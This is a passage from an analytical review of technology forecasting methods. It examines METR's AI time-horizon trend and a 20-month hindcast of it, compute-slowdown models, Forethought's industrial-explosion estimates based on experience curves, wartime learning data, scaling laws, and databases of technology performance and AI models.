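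| Source of uncertainty | Inside METR's intervals? | Possible effect on the 50 per cent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Yes | Often a factor of 2 either way |
| Shape of the success curve | No | Up to 35 per cent lower for recent models |
| Errors in human times | No | Perhaps 30 per cent lower for leading models, but anything from 0 to 60 |
| Failed human attempts | No | 28 to 47 per cent higher |
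| Future change in the trend | No | Unknown |

Most of these errors affect all models similarly, so they move the whole line up or down but change its slope little. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. Long-range forecasts depend mainly on the slope. Kwa and colleagues calculated that halving every horizon would delay the one-month mark by only 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years.

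### Why these records are harder to extend

METR's trend is based on few data points, and they are noisy. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that the confidence intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months later and was plainly the better model. The trend is visible over several years but not from one release to the next.

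Most of the points are also models that set a record. Farmer and Lafond could learn about volatility from years when prices rose instead of falling, but a series of records has no such reversals. It also tends to favour models that were lucky in the test, because a lucky result is more likely to set a record. Claude Opus 4.6, which led in early 2026, had a horizon of 12 hours on all of METR's tasks but only about 7 hours on those METR had kept private. Anthropic, its developer, said it had not trained the model on the public tasks, and METR attributed the difference to the small number of tasks.

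Nagy and colleagues accepted only cost records whose unit had kept the same meaning over time. METR cannot follow that rule, because it has to change its tasks as models improve. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take at least eight hours. This change alone cut the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. Within a month METR considered the larger set nearly exhausted, and by May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses an unrelated set of tasks, estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 38 hours, three times METR's figure, but found a fairly similar doubling time of 4.8 months.

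Doubling an AI's time horizon does not necessarily double its ability, whereas halving a price halves the bill at any starting price. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated from data how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller increase in difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases in time. Some of the progress that METR recorded around 2023 and 2024 may have been easier than it looked. The doublings since early 2025 are all above 30 minutes, so this effect cannot account for them.

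Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further and argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps, so none can be used to tell whether progress is exponential. This is right about general ability, but it doesn't rule out forecasting the length of task that a model can do half the time. That length is a definite quantity, and METR can check later whether it grew as expected. Cunningham (2025), in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, suggests also watching records like Farmer and Lafond's, since useful AI ought to make many ordinary technologies improve faster.

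Even an accurate horizon may be a poor guide to work in a company. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark horizons at 80 per cent reliability with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own staff's use of AI, and found the benchmark horizons were 33 and 41 times as long. These ratios are rough because Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from another index of AI capability. Part of the gap arises because experienced employees work faster than people new to the software. When METR gave contractors some repairs to its own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A task that METR rates at ten hours might therefore take an experienced employee one.

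### A twenty-month hindcast

Enough time has passed to check METR's first forecast. In March 2025 the horizon was about one hour and doubling every seven months. At that rate it would double 2.9 times (20/7) over the next 20 months, reaching about 7.2 hours in November 2026.

That month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months. The 27-hour figure is 3.7 times the forecast, a difference of about 1.9 doublings. On the old trend, models would have needed another 13 months to reach 27 hours.

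The next table starts from one hour in March 2025 and applies each of the rates that Kwa and colleagues gave at the time.

| Doubling time | Where it came from | Implied horizon, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 249 days | Slow end of the 95 per cent interval | 5.4 hours |
| 212 days | Central estimate, 2019 to 2025 | 7.3 hours |
| 171 days | Fast end of the interval | 12 hours |
| 104 days | Models from 2024 only | 58 hours |

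The result is far outside the interval, but it falls between the long-run trend and the 2024 trend. Kwa and colleagues had noticed that progress might be speeding up, but had little confidence in a trend fitted to so few models. In a later version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, they put the doubling time for 2024 models at 143 days, which would have given a forecast of 19 hours. A forecaster in early 2025 could have got almost any answer from 7 to 58 hours by choosing a different start date for the trend line.

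The miss was ordinary by Farmer and Lafond's standards. If their link between fast improvement and high volatility held for the time horizon, its yearly volatility would be about 0.9, and the 95 per cent range for November 2026 would have run from 33 minutes to 96 hours. That range contains the result of 27 hours, about one standard deviation above the centre, while METR's interval did not. However, applying a relation found in prices to AI capability is speculative, and a range that wide is of little use for planning.

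The size of the miss is uncertain because the tasks changed. The 27 hours comes from new, harder tasks with answers that METR could check, and the one hour from the original set. ErnestScribbler estimated that a consistent error in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 (1.2 doublings). For Claude Opus 4.6, two sets of tasks gave horizons 1.7 doublings apart. A difference that large, in the right direction, would account for most of the gap.

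Other evidence suggests that most of the gap is real. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 12 hours on a set that still included most of the original tasks. The seven-month trend implied about 3 hours for that date, so the forecast was already two doublings too low before the new tasks were added. But an increase from 12 hours in February to 27 in November would mean a doubling time of nearly eight months, while METR estimates 3.6. Either the new tasks give lower horizons or the 12-hour estimate was too high, which is plausible given its interval of 5 to 66 hours. Doubling times within one set of tasks are more reliable than comparisons of levels between sets, and all of METR's recent doubling times are far below seven months.

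*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) shows how confusing these readings were at the time. In January, Cotra had forecast a 24-hour horizon for the end of 2026, a little above the long-run trend because recent growth looked faster. By March, after Claude Opus 4.6, she thought this forecast was much too conservative. The November figure is close to her original forecast.

The new set also includes work that calls for judgement, and models did worse on it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The 27-hour figure is weak evidence of how well models do tasks of this kind.

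### Benchmark scores as time series

A single hindcast is only one observation. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) of Columbia University ran many hindcasts on AI benchmarks, though for a different purpose. They wanted to predict how well a model would do on the next year's or month's questions, so they tested 19 open models on 12 collections of dated questions, on tasks such as sorting patents or scientific papers by subject.

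The usual practice is to average a model's scores over all past questions. Using only the latest score instead reduced the average error by about a third for yearly forecasts and a fifth for monthly ones. On monthly data, every statistical time-series method tested did even better. Starting from the latest value had also improved Farmer and Lafond's cost forecasts.

This study uses the same models throughout and varies only the questions, so the result is not evidence for METR's trend, which concerns how much better the next model will be. The result does show that hindcasts on AI benchmarks are practical where enough dated scores exist.

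### What a compute slowdown would do

METR uses an exponential trend because an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It rejects an S-shaped trend because it has seen no sign of slowing, and until the data show a slowdown, tiny changes in them would greatly change the estimated ceiling. Rejecting the S-shaped trend is reasonable, but it leaves forecasters with no estimate of when growth might slow.

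Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, look for the answer in compute. Parker Whitfill is at MIT and Joel Becker at METR, so the paper crosses the divide between the two communities. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which need compute as well. Since the horizon and compute had both grown at steady exponential rates, it follows that

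growth rate of horizon = c × growth rate of compute

where c is a constant. If compute grows half as fast, so does the horizon, because less compute goes into training and algorithms also improve more slowly.

As a check, the three authors compared models of different sizes from two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family share algorithms, so differences in compute should explain most of the differences in horizon. On logarithmic scales, a single slope for all the models and benchmarks explained 91 per cent of the remaining variation, although the line flattened towards the top. The authors inferred most of these horizons from other benchmarks and do not consider the evidence decisive.

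They then used OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute, in which growth slows from about 2028. This moves the projected date for a one-month horizon at 50 per cent reliability from 2029 to 2033. At 80 per cent reliability the delay is seven years, because more of the growth needed to reach that horizon falls in the slow period.

The model's most debatable assumption is that compute, not labour, limits progress in algorithms. If so, AI systems doing research could not speed up progress without more chips. Recent data are also hard to reconcile with the model. The horizon's doubling time has fallen from seven months to 3.6, so its growth rate has nearly doubled, and the model implies that the growth rate of compute should have nearly doubled too.

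*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, gives another reason for the faster growth. Companies had begun to spend much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. This spending could grow very fast only while it was a small part of the total, so the post forecast a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

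Extrapolation requires a record of past progress, which many of the most important tasks lack. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, Erdil (2025) accepts that extending trends is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI can already do at least passably. For tasks that AI cannot do at all, he thinks this method is misleading and nearly always makes forecasts too conservative.

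Erdil gives three examples. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated which jobs computers could take over. They assumed that a computer could do a task only if a programmer could write down rules for it, and deep learning soon proved them wrong. A 2016 table of what AI could do, by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, omits programming, mathematics and answering questions. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add about 0.7 per cent to economic output over ten years. He started from the share of work that language models could already affect, and Erdil objects that this share will grow.

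Erdil prefers to reason from the human brain, which shows that a task is possible with a certain amount of computation. A person's brain performs about 10²⁴ operations by the age of 30, and training the largest AI models has taken more than that since around 2023. On this view, AI still lacks an equally good learning algorithm. Evolution found one using at most 10⁴⁵ operations, a limit that Erdil takes from physics. He estimates that people have used at most 10³⁰ operations on AI so far, and he expects this total to grow a thousandfold by 2030. That growth would cover 3 of the 15 powers of ten between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁵, which gives a 20 per cent chance of finding the algorithm. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true chance of human-level AI by 2030 is well above 10 per cent, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

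Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* concedes much of this. It does not predict when AI will match people at every mental task, because some benchmarks show no progress to extrapolate from and others may leave out what is hardest for AI. It defends extrapolation as a baseline because models that begin to improve at a task as compute grows usually keep improving, so the trends give a minimum that AI will probably reach. The method also makes disagreements easier to settle, because anyone who expects a trend to break has to name a cause.

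One of the report's own examples favours Erdil's approach. The report lists proving a substantial new theorem unaided as a task on which more compute had brought little improvement, so there was no trend from which to predict when AI would manage it. Erdil's approach at least suggests the order in which AI will master tasks. He expects it to master scientific reasoning early, because people are not especially efficient at reasoning scientifically compared with seeing or moving.

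His numbers are less reliable than his examples. The 20 per cent figure assumes that every power of ten up to 10⁴⁵ is equally likely, and that upper limit is the most evolution could have used, not an estimate of what it did use. With a limit of 10⁴⁰, the same calculation gives 30 per cent. It also produces no forecasts that someone could check before 2030, whereas the error in METR's trend was visible after 20 months.

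## Experience curves borrowed for AI forecasts

A forecaster who has no record of a technology can borrow one from similar technologies. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, does this for robots that build other robots. Nobody has yet made robots that can build others unaided, so nobody knows how quickly they would get cheaper. Davidson and Hadshar estimate this mainly from Nagy and colleagues' experience curves for chemicals, hardware and energy. They call the paper a rough research note and warn that they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

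### How robots could multiply

Davidson and Hadshar imagine a time when AI does the thinking and robots do all physical work, including the work of making robots and factories. The number of robots could then grow without human labour. They ask how fast it would grow at first and how much that growth would speed up.

One estimate of the initial speed of growth starts with US manufacturing, which adds value each year equal to about half the value of its buildings and machines. If all of that value went into new buildings and machines, the stock would double in about two years. Better management by AI might make the stock two to four times as productive, which would cut the doubling time to a year or less.

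The other estimate starts with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and works day and night at twice the pace of an average worker. Its labour would be worth about $240,000 a year, so it would pay for itself in five months. Forethought lengthens this to between one and two years, because such rapid growth would need new factories, and then shortens it to about a year, because AI would replace the people who do the planning and design work included in a robot's price today. The main text gives a doubling time of about a year, but the appendix ends with "a few years". The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

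If technology did not improve, the doubling time would stay the same. But if robots became half as expensive to build, the existing robots could build twice as many each year, and the growth rate would double. The forecast therefore depends on how many times production has to double before the cost halves. Forethought estimates between one and five doublings.

The energy supply limits how far robot numbers can grow. Forethought calculates that 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 10¹⁴ humanoid robots, each using as much energy as a human body. Fewer than 100,000 exist, so their number could grow a billionfold, which takes about 30 doublings. If cost halves with every three doublings, it halves ten times, and the doubling time shrinks a thousandfold, from a year to about nine hours. Davidson and Hadshar prefer a minimum doubling time of days or weeks, based on biology.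 Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks.

Their chart of the explosion has no dates, but their assumptions are enough to work some out. If cost follows Wright's law with exponent b, the growth rate rises in proportion to the number of robots raised to the power b. Starting from a doubling time of one year, the time needed to multiply the robots by a factor F is then

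years = (1 − F⁻ᵇ) / (0.693·b)

By this calculation, a billionfold increase takes 7.1 years if cost halves every five doublings, 4.3 years if it halves every three and 1.4 years if it halves with each one. With no learning, it takes 30 years. The speed of the explosion therefore comes mostly from the borrowed learning data.

### What the borrowed numbers measure

Under Wright's law, cost halves after 1/b doublings of cumulative production, so Forethought's figures are values of 1/b. The last column below gives the corresponding learning rates.

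| Sector | Doublings needed to halve cost | Forethought's source | Implied learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 | Nagy and colleagues | 7 to 50% |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 | Nagy and colleagues | 24 to 50% |
| Energy | 2 to 10 | Nagy and colleagues | 7 to 29% |
| Other, mostly electrical | 2 to 5 | Nagy and colleagues | 13 to 29% |
| Whole economy | 3 | Bloom and colleagues | 21% |
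| Moore's law | 0.2 | Bloom and colleagues | 97% |
| Agriculture | 2 to 10 | Bloom and colleagues | 7 to 29% |
| Robots | 1 | ARK Invest | 50% |

The 97 per cent figure is a sign of an error, because it would mean that each doubling of chip production cut the cost to a thirty-second of its previous level. The value in the hardware row, which does come from production data, is at least five times higher than 0.2.

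The explanation is that the three rows from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, do not measure production. These economists studied how much research it takes to keep progress going. They found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The working-paper version of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* gives the equation behind the numbers:

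growth rate of A = α·A⁻ᵝ·S

Here A is the level of productivity, S is research effort, α is a constant and β measures how quickly further progress gets harder. Forethought's 0.2 is the value of β for chips, which improved by about 35 per cent a year while research productivity fell by about 7 per cent a year (7/35 = 0.2). Each doubling of A therefore made the next percentage gain 2⁰·², or about 1.15, times as hard to achieve. For the whole economy β is about 3, so each doubling made the next percentage gain about eight times as hard.

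The equation can be rearranged into something close to an experience curve. Once A has grown a great deal, it is proportional to cumulative research effort raised to the power 1/β. This means β is the number of times cumulative research effort must double for A to double. Converting this into doublings of production requires knowing how fast production grew. For example, chip performance that grows 35 per cent a year doubles about every two years. In that time, cumulative chip production would double once if it also grew 35 per cent a year, and nearly twice if it grew 70 per cent.

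Mixing the two measures has little effect on Forethought's numerical range. Davidson and Hadshar had already excluded Moore's law as an outlier. Their middle value of 3 matches the row for the whole economy, which is about research, but it would also be a fair choice for production, because solar panels have needed about 2.6 doublings and Wright's aeroplanes about 3.1. The upper end of the range is harder to defend, because the rows for chemicals and energy go up to 10 and Forethought does not explain why it stops at 5. With a value of 10, a billionfold increase takes more than 12 years and the doubling time never falls below about six weeks.

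The confusion matters more for what causes the explosion. If research makes robots cheaper, building more of them will not speed up the fall in cost unless research speeds up too. Research probably would speed up in Forethought's scenario, since AI researchers could multiply sooner and faster than robots. In that case, a forecaster should count research rather than robots built. Robots might get much cheaper before factories had built many of them, so the error could make the forecast too slow as easily as too fast.

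The only row about robots is the weakest. It comes from ARK Invest, an investment company, and Forethought notes that ARK does not provide the raw data. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge having no trustworthy experience curve for robots. Some of the chemicals and hardware records also go as low as 1, so Davidson and Hadshar's range does not depend on ARK alone.

The calculation also combines figures for different sets of equipment. Forethought's better estimate of the initial doubling time covers all the buildings and machines in manufacturing, while the billionfold increase counts only humanoid robots. Factories have made furnaces, machine tools and electric motors for more than a century, so each further doubling of their cumulative production takes an enormous amount of new output. Forethought mentions that one kind of equipment with a poor experience curve could hold back everything else.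 If half the cost of expansion went on things that never got cheaper, the growth rate could at most double, however cheap robots became. Installation costs similarly limit how far the price of wind power can fall.

Even for humanoid robots alone, 30 doublings is a very long extrapolation. The forty-year record for solar panels covers about 18.

### Whether a cleverer producer learns faster

All these records describe people learning to make things. In the online discussion of Forethought's note, one reader argued that superintelligent AI would learn along a steeper curve, because it would need fewer experiments and less hands-on experience.

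One of the note's authors replied that greater intelligence would shift the curve without making it steeper. If AI learned ten times as much from each robot as people do, it would reach any given cost after making a tenth as many robots, and its costs would then fall at the usual rate. In Wright's law, multiplying x by 10 leaves b unchanged and multiplies cost by 10⁻ᵇ, a one-time drop of 54 per cent if b is one third.

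The reader asked whether the same would be true of ten-year-olds making robots, so that they would match Tesla after making just ten times as many. The author thought the children would get stuck at a high cost or never produce a working robot, so a difference in ability might show up as an earlier plateau. A permanently steeper curve seemed implausible to the author because the gap in learning per unit would keep widening. If b were one third for people and one half for AI, then after a billionfold increase in AI production, people would have needed to make about 30,000 times as many robots as AI to reach the same cost.

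The reader thought gaps that large were realistic. Modern engineers who know some physics can build a sound rope bridge on the first attempt, while earlier builders might have failed a thousand times first. The author accepted that AI might discover similarly better ways to develop technology, and that a series of such gains could look like a steeper curve.

Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, presents a model that supports the author's first reply. A learner meets situations one after another, some common and some rare, and has a certain probability of mastering each when it comes up. The shape of the learning curve depends mainly on how often the different situations occur. Errors fall exponentially if all situations are equally common, and as a power law, as in Wright's law, if there is a long tail of rare ones. A learner who is twice as likely to master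 each situation moves along the same curve about twice as fast. But Novikov points out that in this model, learning one situation never helps with another. The rope bridge is an example of such help, so the model does not cover the reader's best argument.

The closest evidence comes from wartime shipyards. A 1945 study by Allan Searle found that the rate of cost reduction varied more between yards than between types of ship built in the same yard. This suggests that the producer affects the slope, at least over a few years, but the study cannot show whether the difference would last through 30 doublings.

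### Learning or the passage of time

Even if the borrowed curves were all about production, they would show only that cost fell while production rose. Forethought's scenario also requires that extra production cause robots to become cheaper.

Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, warned economists against this step. His model allows cost to fall with experience and also with time, for instance because other industries invent better materials:

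cost = a·x⁻ᵇ·e⁻ᵐᵗ

Demand grows by itself at a rate d, and it also grows when the product gets cheaper. Call the strength of that response ε, so that a 1 per cent fall in price raises demand by ε per cent. If growth is steady and a researcher fits an ordinary experience curve to the results, the exponent comes out as

measured b = (m + b·d) / (d + ε·m)

A product can show an experience curve with no learning at all. If its cost falls by 6 per cent a year for outside reasons, demand grows by 10 per cent a year on its own, and ε is 1, then production grows by 16 per cent a year and the measured exponent is 0.06/0.16, or 0.375. That is a learning rate of 23 per cent, almost the same as for solar panels. A government that paid for extra production because of this curve would not make the cost fall any faster.

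Putting both time and experience into the regression seldom solves the problem, because their effects are hard to separate while production grows steadily. This matters little for an ordinary price forecast. But in an industrial explosion, production would suddenly grow much faster, and only the part of the price decline that comes from experience would be certain to speed up as well.

To separate the two, a researcher needs a period when production rose and fell for reasons unrelated to price. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses American military production in the Second World War. US defence spending grew almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and military needs determined what factories made. An official review board wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Output rose steeply, levelled off and then fell, rather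 than following a smooth exponential.

Ford's M-20 armoured car shows why this helps. Production reached 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed for each car kept falling. Economies of scale cannot explain those labour savings, because production was shrinking.

Lafond and colleagues assembled three datasets. The first has monthly labour hours for 152 aircraft, ships and vehicles, including unpublished records from Ford's archive. The second has an early and a late unit cost for each of 523 military products, taken partly from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the US National Archives. The third has price indices for War Department contracts. For each dataset, they related the change in log cost to the change in log cumulative production, plus a constant for progress that comes with time. The two middle columns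 below show their exponents converted into the terms of Forethought's table.

| Data | Exponent b | Learning rate | Doublings needed to halve cost | Share of cost decline due to time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours, 152 series | 0.217 | 14% | 4.6 | 33% |
| Unit costs, 523 products | 0.055 | 4% | 18 | 60% |
| Contract prices, 7 branches | 0.106 | 7% | 9.4 | 54% |

The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), concludes that experience and outside progress both lowered costs, "in roughly similar proportions". Nordhaus was therefore right that an ordinary experience curve can exaggerate learning, though some learning did occur.

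For Forethought, the exponents matter more than the shares. Two of the three imply slower learning than any value in its range of one to five doublings. With the initial doubling time again set at one year, a billionfold increase would take 12 years using the exponent for contract prices and 18 using the one for unit costs, if nothing else lowers the cost. The labour figures give 6.6 years, which is within Forethought's range, but they probably overstate learning. Hours per aircraft can fall because a factory has bought more machines, and Peter Thompson's 2001 study of wartime cargo ships attributed most of the improvement in labour productivity to extra equipment.

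These exponents are rough. For contract prices, the learning effect is not statistically significant once the regression includes time, and it disappears if the regression includes a separate time trend for each branch, although the margins of error are large. Lafond and colleagues also had to estimate how much of each product the country had made before the war. They found that time accounts for no more than about 70 per cent of the decline under any plausible estimate. Products differed widely, so an average exponent is a poor guide to any one of them.

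Wartime factories mostly made large numbers of a fixed design, whereas robots would go through many designs, which would leave more room for research to lower their cost. The share due to time includes help from other industries, which would also be speeding up in Forethought's scenario. Lafond and colleagues tested for this help by adding total war spending to their regression and found no consistent effect. Learning could still be faster in an economy where everything accelerates than it is for a single product.

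### Production, research and compute

AI forecasters also use a third curve of this shape, the AI scaling law, which relates a model's prediction error to its training compute. Novikov writes that an engineer planning the next language model "is using Wright's curve, with tokens in place of aircraft" (tokens are the fragments of text a model trains on). The resemblance is only mathematical. Novikov shows that three different mechanisms can produce indistinguishable curves, so a similar shape is not evidence of a shared cause.

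| Relation | Horizontal axis | Vertical axis | What a forecaster may infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience curve | Cumulative production | Cost of one unit | Future cost, given future production, if past conditions continue |
| Returns to research | Research effort | Productivity or another measure of progress | How much research further progress will need |
| AI scaling law | Compute used to train one model | The model's prediction error | The error of a larger model trained in a similar way |

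For a language model, the scaling law has the form

error = E + K·C⁻ᵏ

where C is training compute, E is the error that no amount of compute removes, and K and k are constants. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, illustrates it with a k of 0.063. Each doubling of compute then removes about 4 per cent of the error above E, and halving that error takes 16 doublings, or 60,000 times the compute. At the recent growth rate of four to five times a year, that is seven or eight years. Solar panels needed only 2.6 doublings to halve their cost, but this does not mean that AI learns more slowly than solar manufacturers, because a halved error and a halved price are not comparable achievements.

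Scaling laws have a great advantage over experience curves because they avoid Nordhaus's objection: researchers can choose how much compute to use, train models of several sizes and compare them. But scaling laws do not include money or dates. Lu points out that the time and electricity needed for a given amount of compute depend on the efficiency of chips and software, which the laws leave out. Forecasting a date therefore requires a separate forecast of efficiency and spending, which may also rest on Moore's law or an experience curve. Scaling laws also do not specify which abilities a model with a given error will have.

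Research on AI has returns of its own, which are easy to mistake for a scaling law because computing appears in both. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, model the output of AI research as

output = A·K⁰·²·L⁰·⁸

where K is the total stock of computing power, L is the number of researchers and A is their productivity. They did not choose the exponents to fit the record of AI progress. They took them from how American research organisations divide their income between staff and equipment. With an exponent of 0.2, computing power that doubles every two years makes output double every ten, which is how fast AI papers and patents have grown. Performance on AI benchmarks has doubled every two and a half to three years, much faster than the model predicts. Douglas and Verstyuk suspect that this is partly because AI has taken a growing share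 of the world's computers, while their model holds that share constant.

In this model, doubling the world's computing power while the number of researchers stays the same raises research output by 15 per cent. This relationship describes a whole field over decades, so nobody can use it to predict the error of the next AI model. Similarly, a scaling law may help to forecast when AI will be good enough to direct robots, but not what the ten-millionth robot will cost.

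## Collections of performance data and the search for sudden jumps

University researchers have collected short performance records of many technologies, whereas Epoch AI has collected thousands of records of one, AI. Researchers can pool forecast errors across many technologies to learn how often trends fail to continue, but they cannot tell from AI alone whether its smooth past progress was typical. AI Impacts tried to fill this gap by compiling a history of technology and looking for sudden jumps.

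### The Performance Curve Database

Béla Nagy and his collaborators built the Performance Curve Database at the Santa Fe Institute and put it online. They drew on research articles, government reports, market research and personal communications, and included nearly every dataset that covered enough consecutive years.

Chemicals, such as acrylic fibre and vinyl chloride, make up 39 of the 53 technologies in Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts. Many of these records stop abruptly because they come from a book the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. Longer records also count for more, since they allow more hindcasts. Judging by the lengths Farmer and Lafond list, one record, 79 years of American milk, supplied 1,270 of their 6,391 hindcasts, or about one in five. Lafond and colleagues point out that the milk record measures performance rather than cost.

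The results do not seem to depend on milk. Farmer and Lafond ran trials in which they discarded a random half of the technologies, and about half of those trials must have excluded milk.

Nagy and colleagues think the records almost certainly contain significant errors, whose size nobody can measure directly. They included as many records as possible, rather than trying to correct each one, so that errors in opposite directions would offset each other. This works for random errors but not for errors that many records share. For example, many of the records give prices because costs were unavailable, and prices can fall faster than costs when competition reduces profits.

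Later users have altered the database. Farmer and Lafond removed near-duplicates, which left 66 technologies. Lafond and colleagues took solar prices from three consulting firms, adjusted them for inflation, and, in other records, cut the years that lacked production figures. Anyone repeating one of these studies therefore needs its version of the data.

### Magee's measures of performance

Cost leaves out much of what engineers care about. A battery may cost the same as it did ten years ago but hold twice the charge. Christopher Magee's group at MIT therefore records functional performance, meaning how well a technology does its job, often per unit of weight, time or money. The group measures batteries by energy stored per kilogram, CT scanners by a combination of resolution and scanning time, and wind turbines by watts per dollar.

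*Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) contains the whole collection of 398 observations. Magee and Christopher Benson had gathered most of it by looking for long series in reputable sources, for as many technologies as they could. The series have only 13 observations on average, and those for fuel cells and 3D printing have five each. Annual improvement on the logarithmic scale ranged from 0.012 for hybrid maize, whose yield would take 58 years to double, to 0.65 for optical communication, whose performance doubled in about 13 months.

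Triulzi and Magee calculated these rates only from observations that set a record, which hides any reversals, as it does in METR's trend. But they also published the observations that set no record, so other researchers can redo the calculation. The files are in Mendeley Data, a public archive, under a permanent identifier.

The two academic collections overlap but sometimes disagree. Both put solar panels' rate of improvement at about 0.10 a year. For hard disks, however, Farmer and Lafond's rate is 0.58 and Triulzi and Magee's is 0.32, and for DNA sequencing the rates are 0.84 and 0.29. One hard-disk rate measures cost, while the other measures how much data fits into a cubic centimetre. Both sequencing rates measure cost, so that difference more likely comes from the period covered. Triulzi and Magee's sequencing record ends in 2004 and has only seven observations. A technology's measured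 rate of progress can therefore depend on the metric and the period.

A much larger collection, the *Engineering System Evolution Database*, has more than 100,000 data points on aircraft, cars, rockets, lamps and other products. Its last update was in February 2020.

### Epoch AI's database of models

Epoch AI's database began as the data for the 2022 paper on training compute and has since grown to 3,731 models, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. Epoch AI's *Records* lists columns that include the developer, the release date, the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the training compute and the chips. No column scores a model's performance, although a label marks models that were the best of their time. The database mostly records the inputs to a model, whereas Magee's data record how well a technology performs.

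To enter Epoch AI's database, a model must be reliably documented, learn from data and have actually been trained. Staff then mark some models as notable. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* lists the grounds, which include more than 5,000 citations, more than a million monthly users, a high training cost or the best performance on a recognised test. Staff can also add models at their discretion. Epoch AI's older *Epoch Database Guide* set the citation threshold at 1,000, and Epoch AI still gives that figure elsewhere on its website. Changing the threshold could shift a trend fitted to notable models, even with no change in AI.

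Citations also take years to build up, so a model may become notable long after its release. The academic cost records have a similar hindsight problem. Epoch AI's "frontier" label largely avoids it because the label depends only on how a model's training compute ranked on its release date. But "frontier" means the top five models in *Records* and the top ten in *Data on AI Models*.

Only 38 per cent of the models have a figure for training compute. Many developers do not publish one, so Epoch AI's staff often have to estimate it. They write their reasoning next to the number, which makes their estimates easier to check than most academic cost records. For Meta's Llama 2 70B, they multiplied the hours that Meta's chips ran by the chips' speed and by an assumed 40 per cent utilisation, which gave 7.7 × 10²³ operations. They checked this against the rule of thumb that training takes six operations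 per parameter for each token. With 70 billion parameters and two trillion tokens, the rule gives 8.4 × 10²³, which is 9 per cent more.

According to Epoch AI's *Database updates*, staff add models almost daily and the public file is refreshed every day. Epoch AI's *Changelog* has three entries, from 2024 and 2025, which cover documentation, presentation and methods but no corrections to individual models. Anyone who wants to run hindcasts on the data therefore has to keep dated copies.

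Our World in Data is well suited to hosting both kinds of record. INET Oxford's new programme will publish its data there, and Epoch AI lets any website reproduce its figures if it gives credit.

### AI Impacts' search for sudden jumps

AI Impacts wanted to know whether AI might suddenly jump ahead of its trend, which would leave people little time to prepare. It began collecting historical cases to find out how often other technologies had done so, and describes them in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). The main work lasted until 2020. Katja Grace, Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo were the primary authors.

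The team began with events that looked like breakthroughs, some of which outsiders had suggested in response to a bounty. For each event they chose a measure that it might have affected. For Eli Whitney's cotton gin, a machine for removing seeds from cotton, one measure was the weight of cotton that a person could clean in a day. They gathered earlier figures for the measure, decided whether its past growth looked linear or exponential, and calculated how far ahead of schedule the event was:

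size of jump = progress made ÷ past yearly rate − years elapsed

Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new invention has now raised it to 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years.

The team examined 38 trends in 21 case studies. They counted every jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, and called those of at least a hundred years "large". They called a jump "robust" if they judged by eye that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to stand out from it.

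| Kind of jump | Number found | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Over ten years | 88 | 20 |
| Over a hundred years | 39 | 15 |
| Over ten years and robust | 20 | 16 |
| Over a hundred years and robust | 14 | 12 |

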